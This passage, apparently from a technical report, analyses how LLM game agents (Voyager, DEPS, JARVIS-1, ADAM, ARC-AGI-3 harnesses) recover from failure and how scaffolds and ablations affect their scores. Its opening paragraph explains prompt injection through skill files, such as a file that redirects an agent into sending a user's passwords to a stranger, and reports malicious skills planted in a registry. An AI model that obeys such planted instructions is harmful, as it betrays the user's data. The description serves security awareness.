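Skill files also weaken the separation between competence and goals. A Voyager skill is a function, which GPT-4 can only call or copy from. A skill file consists largely of plain-language instructions, which the harness places in the prompt alongside the agent's goal. Whoever writes the file can therefore try to give the agent a new goal, such as sending the user's passwords to a stranger. Security researchers call such hidden instructions prompt injection.

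According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco reported in March 2026 that a single campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in the public registry ClawHub, about a fifth of its contents. Ordinary carelessness is also common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) audited 31,132 skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025 and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Skills that included scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have one, according to *SkillProbe* (2026), which cites the same audit.

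Such figures could be too low or too high. Marketplaces may have removed the worst skills before the audit, and *Context Matters* (2026) argues that scanners raise many false alarms because they ignore the software project a skill belongs to.

Reviewers can catch some of these problems by reading the files before anyone runs them, but a clean file is only weak evidence that the skill is sound. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), 94.5% of 145 real skills passed the structural checks, but the paper still recommends running a live agent with and without each skill and comparing what the agent does.

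## How the agents respond when a plan fails

Stored skills record what has worked before, but when a plan fails during a game, the agent needs a step that nobody has written down yet. The text exchanged between the software and the language model gives some evidence of where that step came from. Three systems from 2022 and 2023, each building on the one before, show how this way of recovering from failure developed.

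### Failures reported in words

Early planners asked a language model for a list of steps and carried them out on the assumption that each one worked. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), a study of robots rather than games, dropped that assumption. After each step, software reports in the model's prompt whether the step succeeded or which objects the robot can see. In some tests the model could also ask a person a question. The model then writes the next step, without having been retrained for this.

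In one test, a robot arm stacked blocks and sorted food from condiments while researchers added random errors to its movements, so it often missed. The arm finished 20% of runs when it received only a single look at the table at the start, and 90% when it received reports of both the visible objects and the success of each step. In an office kitchen, people deliberately made a mobile robot's actions fail. SayCan, an earlier planner that received no reports of these failures, completed 12.5% of simple handling tasks and none of the others. With both kinds of report, the robot completed between 33% and 75% of tasks, depending on the type, though a person supplied the list of visible objects.

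In the most quoted episode, the model was told to put any two blocks into a purple bowl, but the team had made the purple block too heavy to lift. When a person remarked that it was too heavy, the model proposed to "find a lighter block" and completed the task. When a person wrote "please stop", the model ended the task. The prompt contained no example of either response. Huang and colleagues report that such behaviour was inconsistent, and that the planner sometimes ignored feedback and proposed actions on objects that were not there.

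A success detector or a person, not the language model, detected each of these failures, and the original instruction was still in the prompt when the report arrived.

### Describe, explain, plan

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, tried Inner Monologue in Minecraft and found that it struggled with long chains. A diamond takes at least 13 subgoals in the right order, and a message that step nine failed doesn't identify the mistake in step four that caused it. Their agent, DEPS, adds an explanation between the failure and the new plan:

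$$p_t = \text{CONCAT}(p_{t-1},\, d_t,\, e_t), \qquad P_t = f_{\text{LM}}(p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the prompt after failure number $t$, $d_t$ is a description of the character's situation, $e_t$ is the language model's explanation of what went wrong, and $P_t$ is the new plan. Each prompt is the previous one with more text added at the end. The goal persists after every failure simply because the scaffold never deletes it.

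DEPS also has a trained selector. When the language model proposes several subgoals that would serve equally well, such as chopping oak or acacia, this small network estimates how many game steps each would take from the current view and favours the quickest. The selector raised average success over 71 tasks from 39% to 49%.

The team also limited how many times the agent could replan. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the task groups.

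| Task group | No replanning | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | No set limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic items | 28.6 | 50.6 | 68.1 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Digging down | 15.9 | 17.4 | 48.3 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| Equipment | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 15.2 | 29.2 |
| Iron items | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| A diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

With no set limit, the agent could replan for about seven or eight rounds before the prompt became too long for the language model. Results for basic items stop improving at five rounds, while those for iron items hardly improve until the limit is removed. This pattern fits a process in which each failure reveals one missing requirement, so a plan with six gaps would take six failures to correct.

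However, replanning cannot make up for a controller that fails to find or dig out the ore. The team also ran DEPS in a text-only version of Minecraft that keeps the recipes and mining rules but needs no controller. There it succeeded on the diamond task half the time, compared with 0.59% in the real game, so most of the shortfall on that task came from the controller.

### How JARVIS-1 plans

JARVIS-1, by many of the same researchers, keeps this loop and adds a memory and a check that runs before any failure occurs. Its language model reads only text, so a separate image-matching network compares the screen with about 1,000 prepared sentences, such as one about sheep in the acacia plains. The scaffold then copies the closest matches into the prompt.

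The memory holds plans that succeeded, each filed under its task and the situation in which the agent made it. Given a new task, the language model first reasons backward. For an enchanting table it lists a book, diamonds and obsidian, and the scaffold looks up each of these. It keeps the entries whose task text is similar enough and ranks them by how closely the remembered scene resembles the current one. Wang and colleagues write the whole procedure as:

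$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z), \qquad p_\eta(z \mid x) \propto \text{CLIP}_v(s_z)^\top \text{CLIP}_v(s_x)$$

In the first formula, $x$ is the task, $y$ is a possible plan and $z$ is an entry in memory. The first factor is the entry's weight, and the second is the probability that the language model writes plan $y$ with that entry in its prompt. Suppose two entries have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the model's plan begins with iron 90% of the time when given the first and 20% when given the second. The chance of a plan that begins with iron is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. The second formula gives the weights. It uses CLIP, a network that turns pictures into embeddings, to compare the remembered scene $s_z$ with the current scene $s_x$, and the product of their embeddings is larger when the scenes look alike. In practice,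 the scaffold copies the best-matching plans into the prompt and the model writes one plan.

Before the tests, copies of the agent fill the memory by playing in parallel on tasks that the language model selects from a pool. After four passes, the memory held 425 successful attempts. The agent succeeded more often as the memory grew, and it retrieved more useful plans when it reasoned backward first and compared scenes as well as text.

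A plan is a list of short goals, each with an item, a quantity, the materials and the tool. Another call to the model turns each goal into a phrase the controller can use, so "mine 3 logs" becomes "chop down trees to mine logs". Before execution, the model runs the line-by-line inventory check described earlier, called self-check. If a goal still fails during play, the scaffold prompts the model to explain the failure and write a new plan, as in DEPS.

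### A broken pickaxe

Minecraft's tools wear out, and an iron pickaxe lasts about 250 blocks. In an invented case that follows JARVIS-1's prompts, the task is to make a diamond pickaxe. The character has found one of the three diamonds it needs when its iron pickaxe breaks. It is carrying cobblestone, four planks, a piece of coal, a crafting table and a furnace.

When the goal "mine diamond" fails, the scaffold sends that goal and the inventory to the language model. The model's explanation will be something like "mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and the inventory has none, so the agent must craft one first." The new plan starts as far back in the chain of prerequisites as necessary. The self-check then tracks the sticks through the plan.

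| Step in the new plan | Sticks afterwards |
|---|---|
| Craft 4 sticks from 2 planks | 4 |
| Craft a stone pickaxe | 2 |
| Mine 3 iron ore with the stone pickaxe | 2 |
| Smelt 3 iron ingots | 2 |
| Craft an iron pickaxe | 0 |
| Mine 2 diamonds | 0 |
| Craft a diamond pickaxe | fails, needs 2 |

The fix is to make eight sticks from all four planks at the start. An agent that learned this only at the end would have to climb back to the surface for wood.

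When a tool breaks, the game reports the failure, the scaffold passes it on and preserves the task, and the language model infers that the agent needs that tool to mine diamonds and a stone pickaxe to mine iron. The controller, STEVE-1, follows digging instructions but keeps no record of their purpose.

### Success on the diamond tasks

Wang and colleagues tested JARVIS-1 on more than 200 tasks against four other planners, which they adapted to Minecraft themselves. "GPT" below is a language model that plans once and gets no feedback. The figures are average success rates in percent.

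| Task group | GPT | ReAct | Inner Monologue | DEPS | JARVIS-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 27.30 | 40.31 | 60.15 | 80.23 | 88.84 |
| Stone | 20.21 | 39.00 | 52.86 | 69.27 | 88.69 |
| Iron | 3.27 | 4.61 | 5.20 | 16.92 | 34.63 |
| Diamond | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 2.42 | 8.99 |

The agents rank in the same order in every row, and each one adds something to the previous agent's response to failure. JARVIS-1, the last, also had an advantage from before the test. It had played through the whole pool of tasks and could look up its successes, whereas DEPS had no memory. JARVIS-1 usually needed two or three rounds of replanning where DEPS needed more than six, and memory probably accounts for much of the difference. The low figures in the diamond row rest on very few successes, so the gap between 0.35% and 0.96% means little.

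DEPS scores 2.42% here and 0.59% in its own paper mainly because the tests differ. The 0.59% is for obtaining a single diamond in ten minutes of play, while the 2.42% is an average over seven diamond-related tasks with thirty minutes of play.

### JARVIS-1 against VPT

Wang and colleagues compared JARVIS-1 with VPT, a policy that OpenAI trained on videos and then by reinforcement learning. They report that VPT made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games after 20 minutes and in 3% after 60, while JARVIS-1 went from 6.2% to 12.5%. They attribute the difference to how the agents responded when a pickaxe broke. JARVIS-1 planned a replacement, whereas VPT dug at stone with unsuitable tools or crafted things it didn't need.

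The JARVIS-1 abstract gives a fivefold advantage in reliability, while the main text describes it as "more than doubled". Both figures come from the same results. The doubling compares 6.2% with 2.5%. The fivefold figure appears to compare JARVIS-1 after an hour, at 12.5%, with VPT after 20 minutes. When both have an hour, the ratio is about four.

Neither ratio measures planning fairly, because the two agents did not play the same game. The VPT column below comes from Baker and colleagues.

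| | JARVIS-1 | VPT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting items | an iron axe | none |
| Crafting and smelting | one command | mouse movements in the game's menus |
| Hostile monsters | off | on |
| Light | permanent day, night vision | ordinary day and night |
| Items after death | kept | dropped |
| Iron pickaxe | 34% in 10 minutes | over 80% in 10 minutes |
| At least one diamond | 9% in 30 minutes | almost 20% in 10 minutes |
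| Diamond pickaxe | 6% in 30 minutes | 2.5% in 10 minutes |

According to the main text of JARVIS-1, agents start with an empty inventory, but the task tables list an iron axe for the diamond tasks. The axe speeds up wood-chopping but cannot mine stone or ore, so the character still has to make every pickaxe in the chain. The axe probably matters less than the other settings. The main text also gives 20 minutes for the 6.2% result, while the task tables allow 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes.

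VPT mined better than JARVIS-1, and it worked faster under harder rules. JARVIS-1 did better only on the final item, which requires three diamonds and, for VPT, another round of precise mouse work at a crafting table.

These objections weaken the change between 20 and 60 minutes less than they weaken the headline ratio. The share of games in which an agent has ever made an item can only rise with time, so the rising curve doesn't by itself support Wang and colleagues' view that JARVIS-1 keeps improving its skills during play. An agent with a constant 6.2% chance in each half hour would succeed in 12% of hour-long games, almost exactly what they report. A policy with a constant 2.5% chance in each 20 minutes would reach 7% in an hour, but VPT reached only 3%. The evidence therefore suggests that JARVIS-1 continued to function after its tools broke and VPT mostly didn't.

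VPT's training explains a good deal of this. Its training games lasted ten minutes, so it had no practice at what comes later. The reward counted only one iron pickaxe per game, so a second one could increase the reward only by helping VPT get diamonds later. The algorithm also discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.999, normally applied at every step. At 20 steps a second, a reward three minutes away keeps about 3% of its value. Training therefore gave VPT almost no reason to learn to replace a tool. JARVIS-1 needed no training for this, since its language model could already connect "no pickaxe" with "make a pickaxe".

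### The case for means-end reasoning

In philosophy, means-end reasoning is taking a step because one believes it will achieve an aim. The sign of it is that the step changes when the belief changes, while the aim stays the same.

The agents in this section fit that description fairly well. In the pickaxe case, the agent keeps its goal fixed and can revise everything below it. JARVIS-1 searches backward from the goal to its requirements, which is textbook means-end reasoning. In Inner Monologue's simulated tests, a policy trained directly on a few block-moving tasks scored 0% on all four kinds of new task, while the language model with feedback on its progress scored from 6% to 86%. The model also proposed a lighter block without an example to copy.

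A sceptic can accept all of this and still attribute the goal pursuit to the loop as a whole rather than to the language model. After each failure, the scaffold calls the model afresh with the goal, the failure report and the inventory. The model answers a question about Minecraft each time, and the pursuit consists of asking again. This seems right about persistence, which the scaffold provides. It explains the choice of a new step less well, because no line of the scaffold connects a missing pickaxe with iron. A better objection is that the model may only be recalling that connection from its training data.

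### Minecraft with different recipes

Changing the recipes tests whether an agent relies on recall. In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) removed some requirements from the chain and added others. They compared their agent, also called ADAM, with Voyager, ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, all using the same version of GPT-4. Under the normal recipes, Voyager found diamonds in two of three runs. Under the altered ones, ADAM reached diamonds, but none of the other four agents got beyond raw iron within the step limit.

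ADAM learns the game's rules by experiment. The scaffold gives the character every item found so far, runs an action whose name it hides from the language model, and records what the character used up and gained. The model then guesses which items the action required. If it lists a log and a crafting table for making planks, the scaffold repeats the action without the table. Planks still appear, so the scaffold removes the table from the list. When it repeats the action without the log, no planks appear, so the log stays on the list.

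This supports the suspicion about recall. Voyager also received error messages and could retry, but that was not enough when the knowledge was misleading. A further test complicates this finding, however. Yu and Lu swapped the language model inside ADAM and counted how many of 35 attempts succeeded.

| Language model | Normal recipes | Altered recipes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 32 |
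| Llama 2, 70B | 23 | 16 |
| Llama 2, 70B, fine-tuned on Minecraft questions | 27 | 15 |
| Llama 2, 13B, fine-tuned on Minecraft questions | 5 | 0 |

Extra Minecraft knowledge helped the larger Llama model under normal recipes but not under altered ones. GPT-4 Turbo's performance did not drop under altered recipes, and it could infer unfamiliar requirements once the evidence had been gathered for it. The rival agents therefore seem to have failed partly because they did not run the right experiments, which the scaffold runs in ADAM.

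The main comparison had only three runs per agent. Unlike a player, ADAM worked from 41 ready-made actions and could start a fresh game with whatever inventory an experiment required. The same two researchers also adapted the rival agents.

*Mars* (2024) reports a related result from altered versions of Crafter, a simpler survival game. In one type of altered world, a ReAct agent did worse with the game's standard rules in its prompt than without them. The researchers suggest that emphasizing ordinary knowledge made it harder for the agent to deal with a world that contradicted it.

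An agent can reason from means to ends with false beliefs, as a cook does with a misprinted recipe. The important test is how quickly the agent corrects those beliefs when it meets contrary evidence, and the agents of 2023 did poorly on it. All the language models in these tests are now two or more generations old, so the results are weak evidence about whether a current model would need ADAM's components.

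### Whether the explanation does any work

When JARVIS-1 produces an explanation and then a sensible plan, the plan might not follow from the explanation. Stated reasoning is called faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer. A language model could write "I have no pickaxe" as a plausible remark and derive the plan from the inventory, which is in the same prompt.

The table of replanning rounds doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, since each round also adds a description and another attempt. Comparing planners gives better evidence. Averaged over all 71 tasks, DEPS without its selector succeeded 39% of the time, against 22% for Inner Monologue, which gets feedback but no separate explanation. But the two ran on different OpenAI models. The method from *Code as Policies*, adapted to Minecraft and run on the same model as DEPS, succeeded 26% of the time. DEPS therefore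 still did better with the model held fixed, although these two systems also differ in their prompts and feedback.

A direct test would keep the failure report unchanged but replace the explanation with a false one, such as that the character lacks a furnace when it actually lacks a pickaxe. If the next plan builds a furnace, the explanation is steering the agent, but if the plan makes a pickaxe anyway, the explanation probably has little influence. The published ablations of DEPS vary the selector and the number of rounds, and those of JARVIS-1 vary the language model and the memory, so neither set tests this. Some planners in Inner Monologue ignored what their prompts said about the scene, which is a reason not to assume that the explanation steers the agent.

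Written reasoning without feedback from the game helped much less. In the tests of DEPS, a planner that wrote out its reasoning before making a single plan averaged a 19% success rate, compared with 15% for one that didn't, and it did worse on hunting and cooking. ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action, clearly beat the one-shot planner on wood and stone, but by little more than a percentage point on iron. These results may understate ReAct, because rival teams wrote the versions tested, for a game it was not designed for.

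JARVIS-1's self-check corrects plans without feedback from the game. It catches a plan that contradicts the model's own recipes, as in the stick example, where the check only has to add up the sticks. It misses a wrong recipe, because the model that wrote the plan also supplies the recipes for checking it. If the game had been altered so that a stone pickaxe took four cobblestones, the self-check would pass a plan with three, and the mistake would show up only when the crafting failed.

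## What happens when a component is removed or replaced

Swapping an agent's explanation of a failure for a false one would be an ablation. Researchers keep everything else the same and credit the changed component with the difference in performance. If the full agent scores $S$ and the agent without component $i$ scores $S_{-i}$, they usually report the loss as a fraction of the full score:

$$L_i = \frac{S - S_{-i}}{S}$$

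If an agent finds 60 items with a component and 15 without it, removing the component reduces the number of items found by 75%. Voyager's results show why this does not mean that the component accounts for 75% of the agent's performance.

### One change at a time in Voyager and JARVIS-1

Guanzhi Wang and colleagues tested Voyager's main parts by removing or replacing them. Zihao Wang and colleagues varied JARVIS-1's language model, its memory and the practice tasks that fill that memory.

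| Agent | What changed | What stayed the same | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | The next task is a random pick from 101 items | Code writing, feedback, checker, skill library | 93% fewer items |
| Voyager | The tasks come from a fixed list of ten that ends with a diamond | Code writing, feedback, checker, skill library | Fewer items |
| Voyager | Nothing checks whether a task succeeded | Curriculum, skill library, other feedback | 73% fewer items |
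| Voyager | GPT-3.5 writes the code | GPT-4 still picks tasks and checks results | GPT-4 finds 5.7 times as many items |
| Voyager | No skill library | Curriculum, feedback, checker | Progress flattens late in the run |
| Voyager | A later version of GPT-4 | Everything else | Roughly none |
| JARVIS-1 | ChatGPT or GPT-4 as the planner | Controller, tasks, way of filling the memory | Nearly identical success rates |
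| JARVIS-1 | LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, as the planner | Controller, tasks, way of filling the memory | Much lower, especially on long tasks |
| JARVIS-1 | LLaMA2-13B, fine-tuned on Minecraft text, as the planner | Controller, tasks, way of filling the memory | Close to ChatGPT |
| JARVIS-1 | Random or human-written practice tasks | Controller, number of practice passes | Fewer diamond pickaxes within an hour |

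Voyager found 63 items on average. Replacing its automatic curriculum with a random one cut that by 93%, to about 4, which is roughly what ReAct and Reflexion managed. Removing the step that checks whether a task is done cut it by 73%, to about 17, and having GPT-3.5 write the code instead of GPT-4 cut it by 82%, to about 11. The three losses add up to 248%, so they can't be read as each component's separate share of the result.

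The losses add up to more than 100% because each part is useful only when the others work. Suppose the random curriculum assigns a diamond sword when the character has nothing. GPT-4 writes a program, the program fails, and the checker correctly reports the failure. After four rounds the scaffold moves on to another random item. The code writer and the checker work as well as before, but no program enters the library because the task was unachievable. A sensible order of tasks also achieves little if the programs crash. Removing any one part can therefore eliminate most of the performance, so the loss from removing a part does not measure its share of the credit.

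Dividing the credit properly would require testing combinations of parts. Six parts that can each be present or absent make 64 versions of the agent, or 192 runs at three runs each. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, could then divide the credit by averaging what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be assembled. Wang and colleagues tested only single changes to Voyager, so their figures can show that a part matters but not its share of the credit.

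Removing one part can also change how the rest of the agent behaves. Without the checker, Voyager cannot detect when a task is complete, so it uses four rounds on every task, even one that succeeded on the first. A run of 160 rounds then covers at most 40 tasks, so some of the 73% loss comes from rounds wasted on tasks that were already complete.

The hand-written curriculum has a different flaw. Its ten tasks go from mining three logs to mining one diamond, but Wang and colleagues scored it on the number of different items found. An agent that followed the list perfectly would find perhaps fifteen kinds. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-4 orders tasks better than a person would.

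The curriculum consists of a call to GPT-4, a prompt in which the researchers wrote the top-level goal, and code that lists completed tasks. The random version removes all three at once, so the 93% loss does not show how much of the agent's goal pursuit comes from GPT-4's judgement rather than from the prompt or the code.

### A better model helps where the model is the limit

Replacing GPT-4 with a weaker model made Voyager perform much worse but had almost no effect on JARVIS-1. The weaker models were similar, since Voyager was tested with GPT-3.5 and JARVIS-1 with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. The JARVIS-1 paper attributes its result to the agent's memory, which lets a weaker model adapt plans that have already worked.

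The kind of work may matter as well. JARVIS-1's language model writes a short list of steps, while Voyager's has to write JavaScript that runs, which gives a weak model more room for error.

A better planner may also have had no way to show its advantage. Wang and colleagues observed that JARVIS-1's controller, STEVE-1, often limited success in diamond tasks because it could not carry out the planner's short instructions perfectly. If the controller fails to dig out the ore, a good plan and a mediocre one score the same. They based this on watching the agent, not on replacing the controller. But results from DEPS also suggest that the controller limits success, since DEPS got diamonds far more often in the text-only Minecraft, which needs no controller.

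The LLaMA2 results seem to separate knowledge from planning ability. The 70B model did much worse than a 13B model that had been trained on Minecraft text, despite being more than five times its size. The team concluded that the larger model lacked knowledge of the game.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, each version of JARVIS-1 filled its own memory during practice, so swapping the model also changed the memory, and a weak planner probably had fewer good plans to look up during the test. Second, the result did not carry over to ADAM, in which a fine-tuned 13B Llama 2 model did far worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two systems differed in both their fine-tuning data and the demands of their scaffolds, and extra knowledge closed the gap only in JARVIS-1.

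### The same models with and without a scaffold

Later benchmarks vary the scaffold itself. In *GameBench* (2024), GPT-3 without a scaffold played strategy games about as well as random choice, and GPT-4 played worse. Agents that wrote out their reasoning before each move did best, but still worse than people. *BALROG* (2024) used the plain model as its baseline on six games and let other researchers add prompting methods. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, has students do the same, running the plain models first and then their own agent.

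*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested 13 models on six well-known games with and without a scaffold. The scaffold has a perception module, which turns the screen into text such as "Box at (2,3)", and a memory module, which supplies recent moves and written lessons from past mistakes. The models beat random play in 60% of runs without the scaffold and 86.7% with it.

That average combines two quite different patterns. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles together. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The table gives average scores, though most of the o3 results come from a single run.

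| Model | 2048, scaffold off | 2048, scaffold on | Sokoban, scaffold off | Sokoban, scaffold on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 106.0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.4 | 106.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114.2 | 113.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 117.3 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| o3 | 128.2 | 128.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Random play | 100.4 | | 0 | |

In 2048, the scaffold helped only the weak models, and even with it they barely beat random play. In Sokoban, it helped only the strong models, which could plan several pushes ahead but had trouble reading the board from a picture. The weak models could not plan that far, so knowing exactly where the boxes were did not help them.

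For some models, *lmgame-Bench* also tested the memory and perception modules separately, giving the full set of four combinations that Voyager's ablations lack. In Sokoban, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0 with neither module, 0.3 with memory, 0.7 with perception and 2.3 with both. Removing memory from the full scaffold lowers the score by 70%, and removing perception lowers it by 87%, so the losses again add up to more than 100%. The scores vary a lot over only three runs, but the two modules do seem to improve the score more together than the sum of their separate gains. For GPT-4o in 2048, by contrast, memory alone gave the entire improvement.

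This scaffold also relies partly on a language model. OpenAI's o3 writes the lessons in the memory module and describes the screen in Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney, a courtroom game. When GPT-4o scores higher with the scaffold on, some of the gain may come from o3's weights.

*Orak* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) varied the scaffold's thinking steps across 12 commercial video games. The model either chose an action directly or first reflected on its last action, planned subtasks, or did both. In Minecraft, GPT-4o scored 0 out of 100 when acting directly, 13 with planning, 50 with reflection and 50 with both. A fuller scaffold modelled on Voyager, with knowledge lookup and a skill library, raised its score to 71, about the same as human novices. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, scored 0 with all four simpler scaffolds. Two much larger open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, also scored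 0 with the Voyager-style scaffold.

Adding a reflection or planning step did not always help GPT-4o. In Ace Attorney, reflection raised its score from 50 to 85, but adding planning as well lowered it to 53. In the battle game Darkest Dungeon, it did best with no extra steps. In StarCraft II, it won half its matches when acting directly, none with reflection, half with planning and all with both. There were few matches, but in them reflection helped only when combined with planning, so a test of reflection alone would not have shown the benefit.

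Park and colleagues chose the default scaffold for each game based on what worked best for GPT-4o, then ran all 15 models in it. GPT-5, the newer model, solved the Baba Is You puzzle every time, while GPT-4o scored 20 out of 100. Yet GPT-5 had the same average rank as GPT-4o and won only one of its four StarCraft II matches. Using a scaffold chosen for another model may have lowered GPT-5's performance, but four matches are too few to tell.

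### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The largest recent gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract, turn-based games on a flat grid, with fixed rules and definite endings. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people.

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra played these games in two scaffolds. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by OpenAI, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the conversation when it grows too long (compaction). The "reasoning effort" setting in the table controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

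| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 37 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than in the Standard harness, and it cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Reasoning effort strongly affects the score in the Standard harness but hardly matters in the Provider Adapter harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with reasoning effort at "none" in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

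An earlier test explains much of this. OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. With reasoning preserved and compaction turned on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra showed the same pattern.

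It isn't clear which of the two harnesses counts as the plain model. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning in view, so the Standard harness removes something they have come to rely on. But ARC Prize wants to test every company's model under the same conditions, and it expects a truly general system to cope with them. It now publishes both scores. A fair comparison between models requires the same harness for both, but The Next Web found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness.

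Other developers have reported similar jumps. Strands Agents, which makes an agent scaffold, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its scaffold, compared with 30.16% in the official test. The company measured this itself, and its announcement does not specify which set of games it used. The benchmark's rules keep scaffolds built for these games off the official leaderboard. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives them a separate community leaderboard and warns against treating the scores there as evidence of progress toward general intelligence.

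Voyager's scaffold repeats the task in every prompt, so the task is never lost. In ARC-AGI-3, the model isn't told the goal and has to infer it from what happens on the screen. The inferred goal then exists only in the model's notes or reasoning, so if the scaffold deletes the reasoning and the notes are incomplete, the model has to infer the goal again. The weights provide the inference, but whether the inferred goal lasts beyond the next move depends on the scaffold.

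### Do stronger models need less scaffold?

The OpenKAGE experiment, in which a plain loop around a 2026 model beat a rebuilt Voyager, suggests that stronger models gain less from added components. The 2048 results also fit this pattern. The Sokoban results do not, because the strongest model gained the most, and neither do the Minecraft results in *Orak*, where the weakest models gained nothing.

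These results make more sense if a scaffold helps most when a game is moderately hard for the model. The model would succeed at an easy game without the scaffold, and if a game is far too hard, it can't make use of what the scaffold provides, so even repeated reflection won't produce a good move.

Measuring how much a model needs a component is also difficult, because the answer depends on whether we compare gains in points or in proportion. The two memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points, almost tripling it. The Provider Adapter harness raised the score of Astra, the stronger model, by 37 points, but multiplied it by only 1.6. The two tests also used different sets of games, so neither comparison is exact.

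It may help more to separate two things that scaffolds do. Some parts, such as Voyager's curriculum, the reflection step in *Orak* and a list of planning rules, make decisions or prompt the model to make them. A stronger model can do more of this unprompted. Other parts give the model access to things like its earlier reasoning, a readable version of the board or a way to act. Even a stronger model cannot recover a record that the scaffold has deleted. If this is right, stronger models should need fewer decisions from the scaffold but still depend on it for access, which is roughly the pattern in the Minecraft and ARC-AGI-3 results.

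Some of the decision-making scaffold has moved into the model. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that chain-of-thought, having a model write out its reasoning first, began as something outsiders added to GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. It expects other general ideas to follow. Park and colleagues did this deliberately on a small scale by fine-tuning small models on recordings of strong models playing with the reflection and planning steps. Llama-3.2-3B's score rose from 12 to 40 in the fighting game Street Fighter III and from 0 to 10.7 in the card game Slay the Spire, in levels or with characters that it had not trained on. But most of the gain came from producing valid moves more reliably, and the model's score in StarCraft II remained 0.

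Strong models also build their own scaffolding when they can run code. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own tools for each ARC-AGI-3 game, according to ARC Prize. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. These programs serve much the same purposes as Voyager's skills and checker.

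In studies outside games, the effect of replacing a component can vary widely in size. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.2%, 64.6% and 68.3% on research tasks in three different harnesses, with the highest score in Mini-SWE-Agent, a deliberately small one. Five models in a single harness, Claude Code, ranged from 51.3% to 62.2%, so the choice of model mattered somewhat more than the choice of harness. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), switching between three harnesses changed Claude Opus 4.6's average quality score on investment-banking tasks by only 0.3, although one harness cost 30% more to run than another.

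The harness that works best can also depend on the model. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tested harnesses that AI models had built. MiniMax M3 averaged 0.34 in one built by Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.11 in Claude Code, but GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 did better in Claude Code. With only five tasks, one extra success shifts the results noticeably. Still, the results suggest that a ranking of harnesses made with one model may not hold for another, as with *Orak*'s defaults.

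A harness can also look better because it gives a model more attempts. To control for this, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) uses the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games to compare agents that revise their own harness with agents that keep refining their play in a fixed one. It reports clear benefits from the revisions, so extra attempts do not seem to be the whole explanation in these games.

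### Scores and goals

Every ablation in this section measures how much an agent achieved, not what it was trying to do. When GPT-3.5 wrote Voyager's code, the agent found far fewer items, but GPT-4 was still choosing the tasks and the loop was still retrying them, so the agent had the same aim and was less able to achieve it. With the random curriculum, Voyager scored almost nothing, but it still took on new goals and worked on each one for up to four rounds, retrying when programs failed. It would therefore meet two of the three marks of flexible goal pursuit reasonably well.

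High scores can also mislead about goal pursuit. Random play scored 100.4 in 2048, well above GPT-4o without a scaffold, even though random key presses aren't aimed at any goal.

The score may also measure something other than the agent's goal. Voyager's hand-written curriculum was aimed at obtaining a diamond, but the researchers counted items. ARC-AGI-3 gives higher scores for finishing in fewer actions, but OpenAI points out that the models are not told how they will be scored. A model that explores a game fully before solving it loses points, even though its goal might well justify the exploration.

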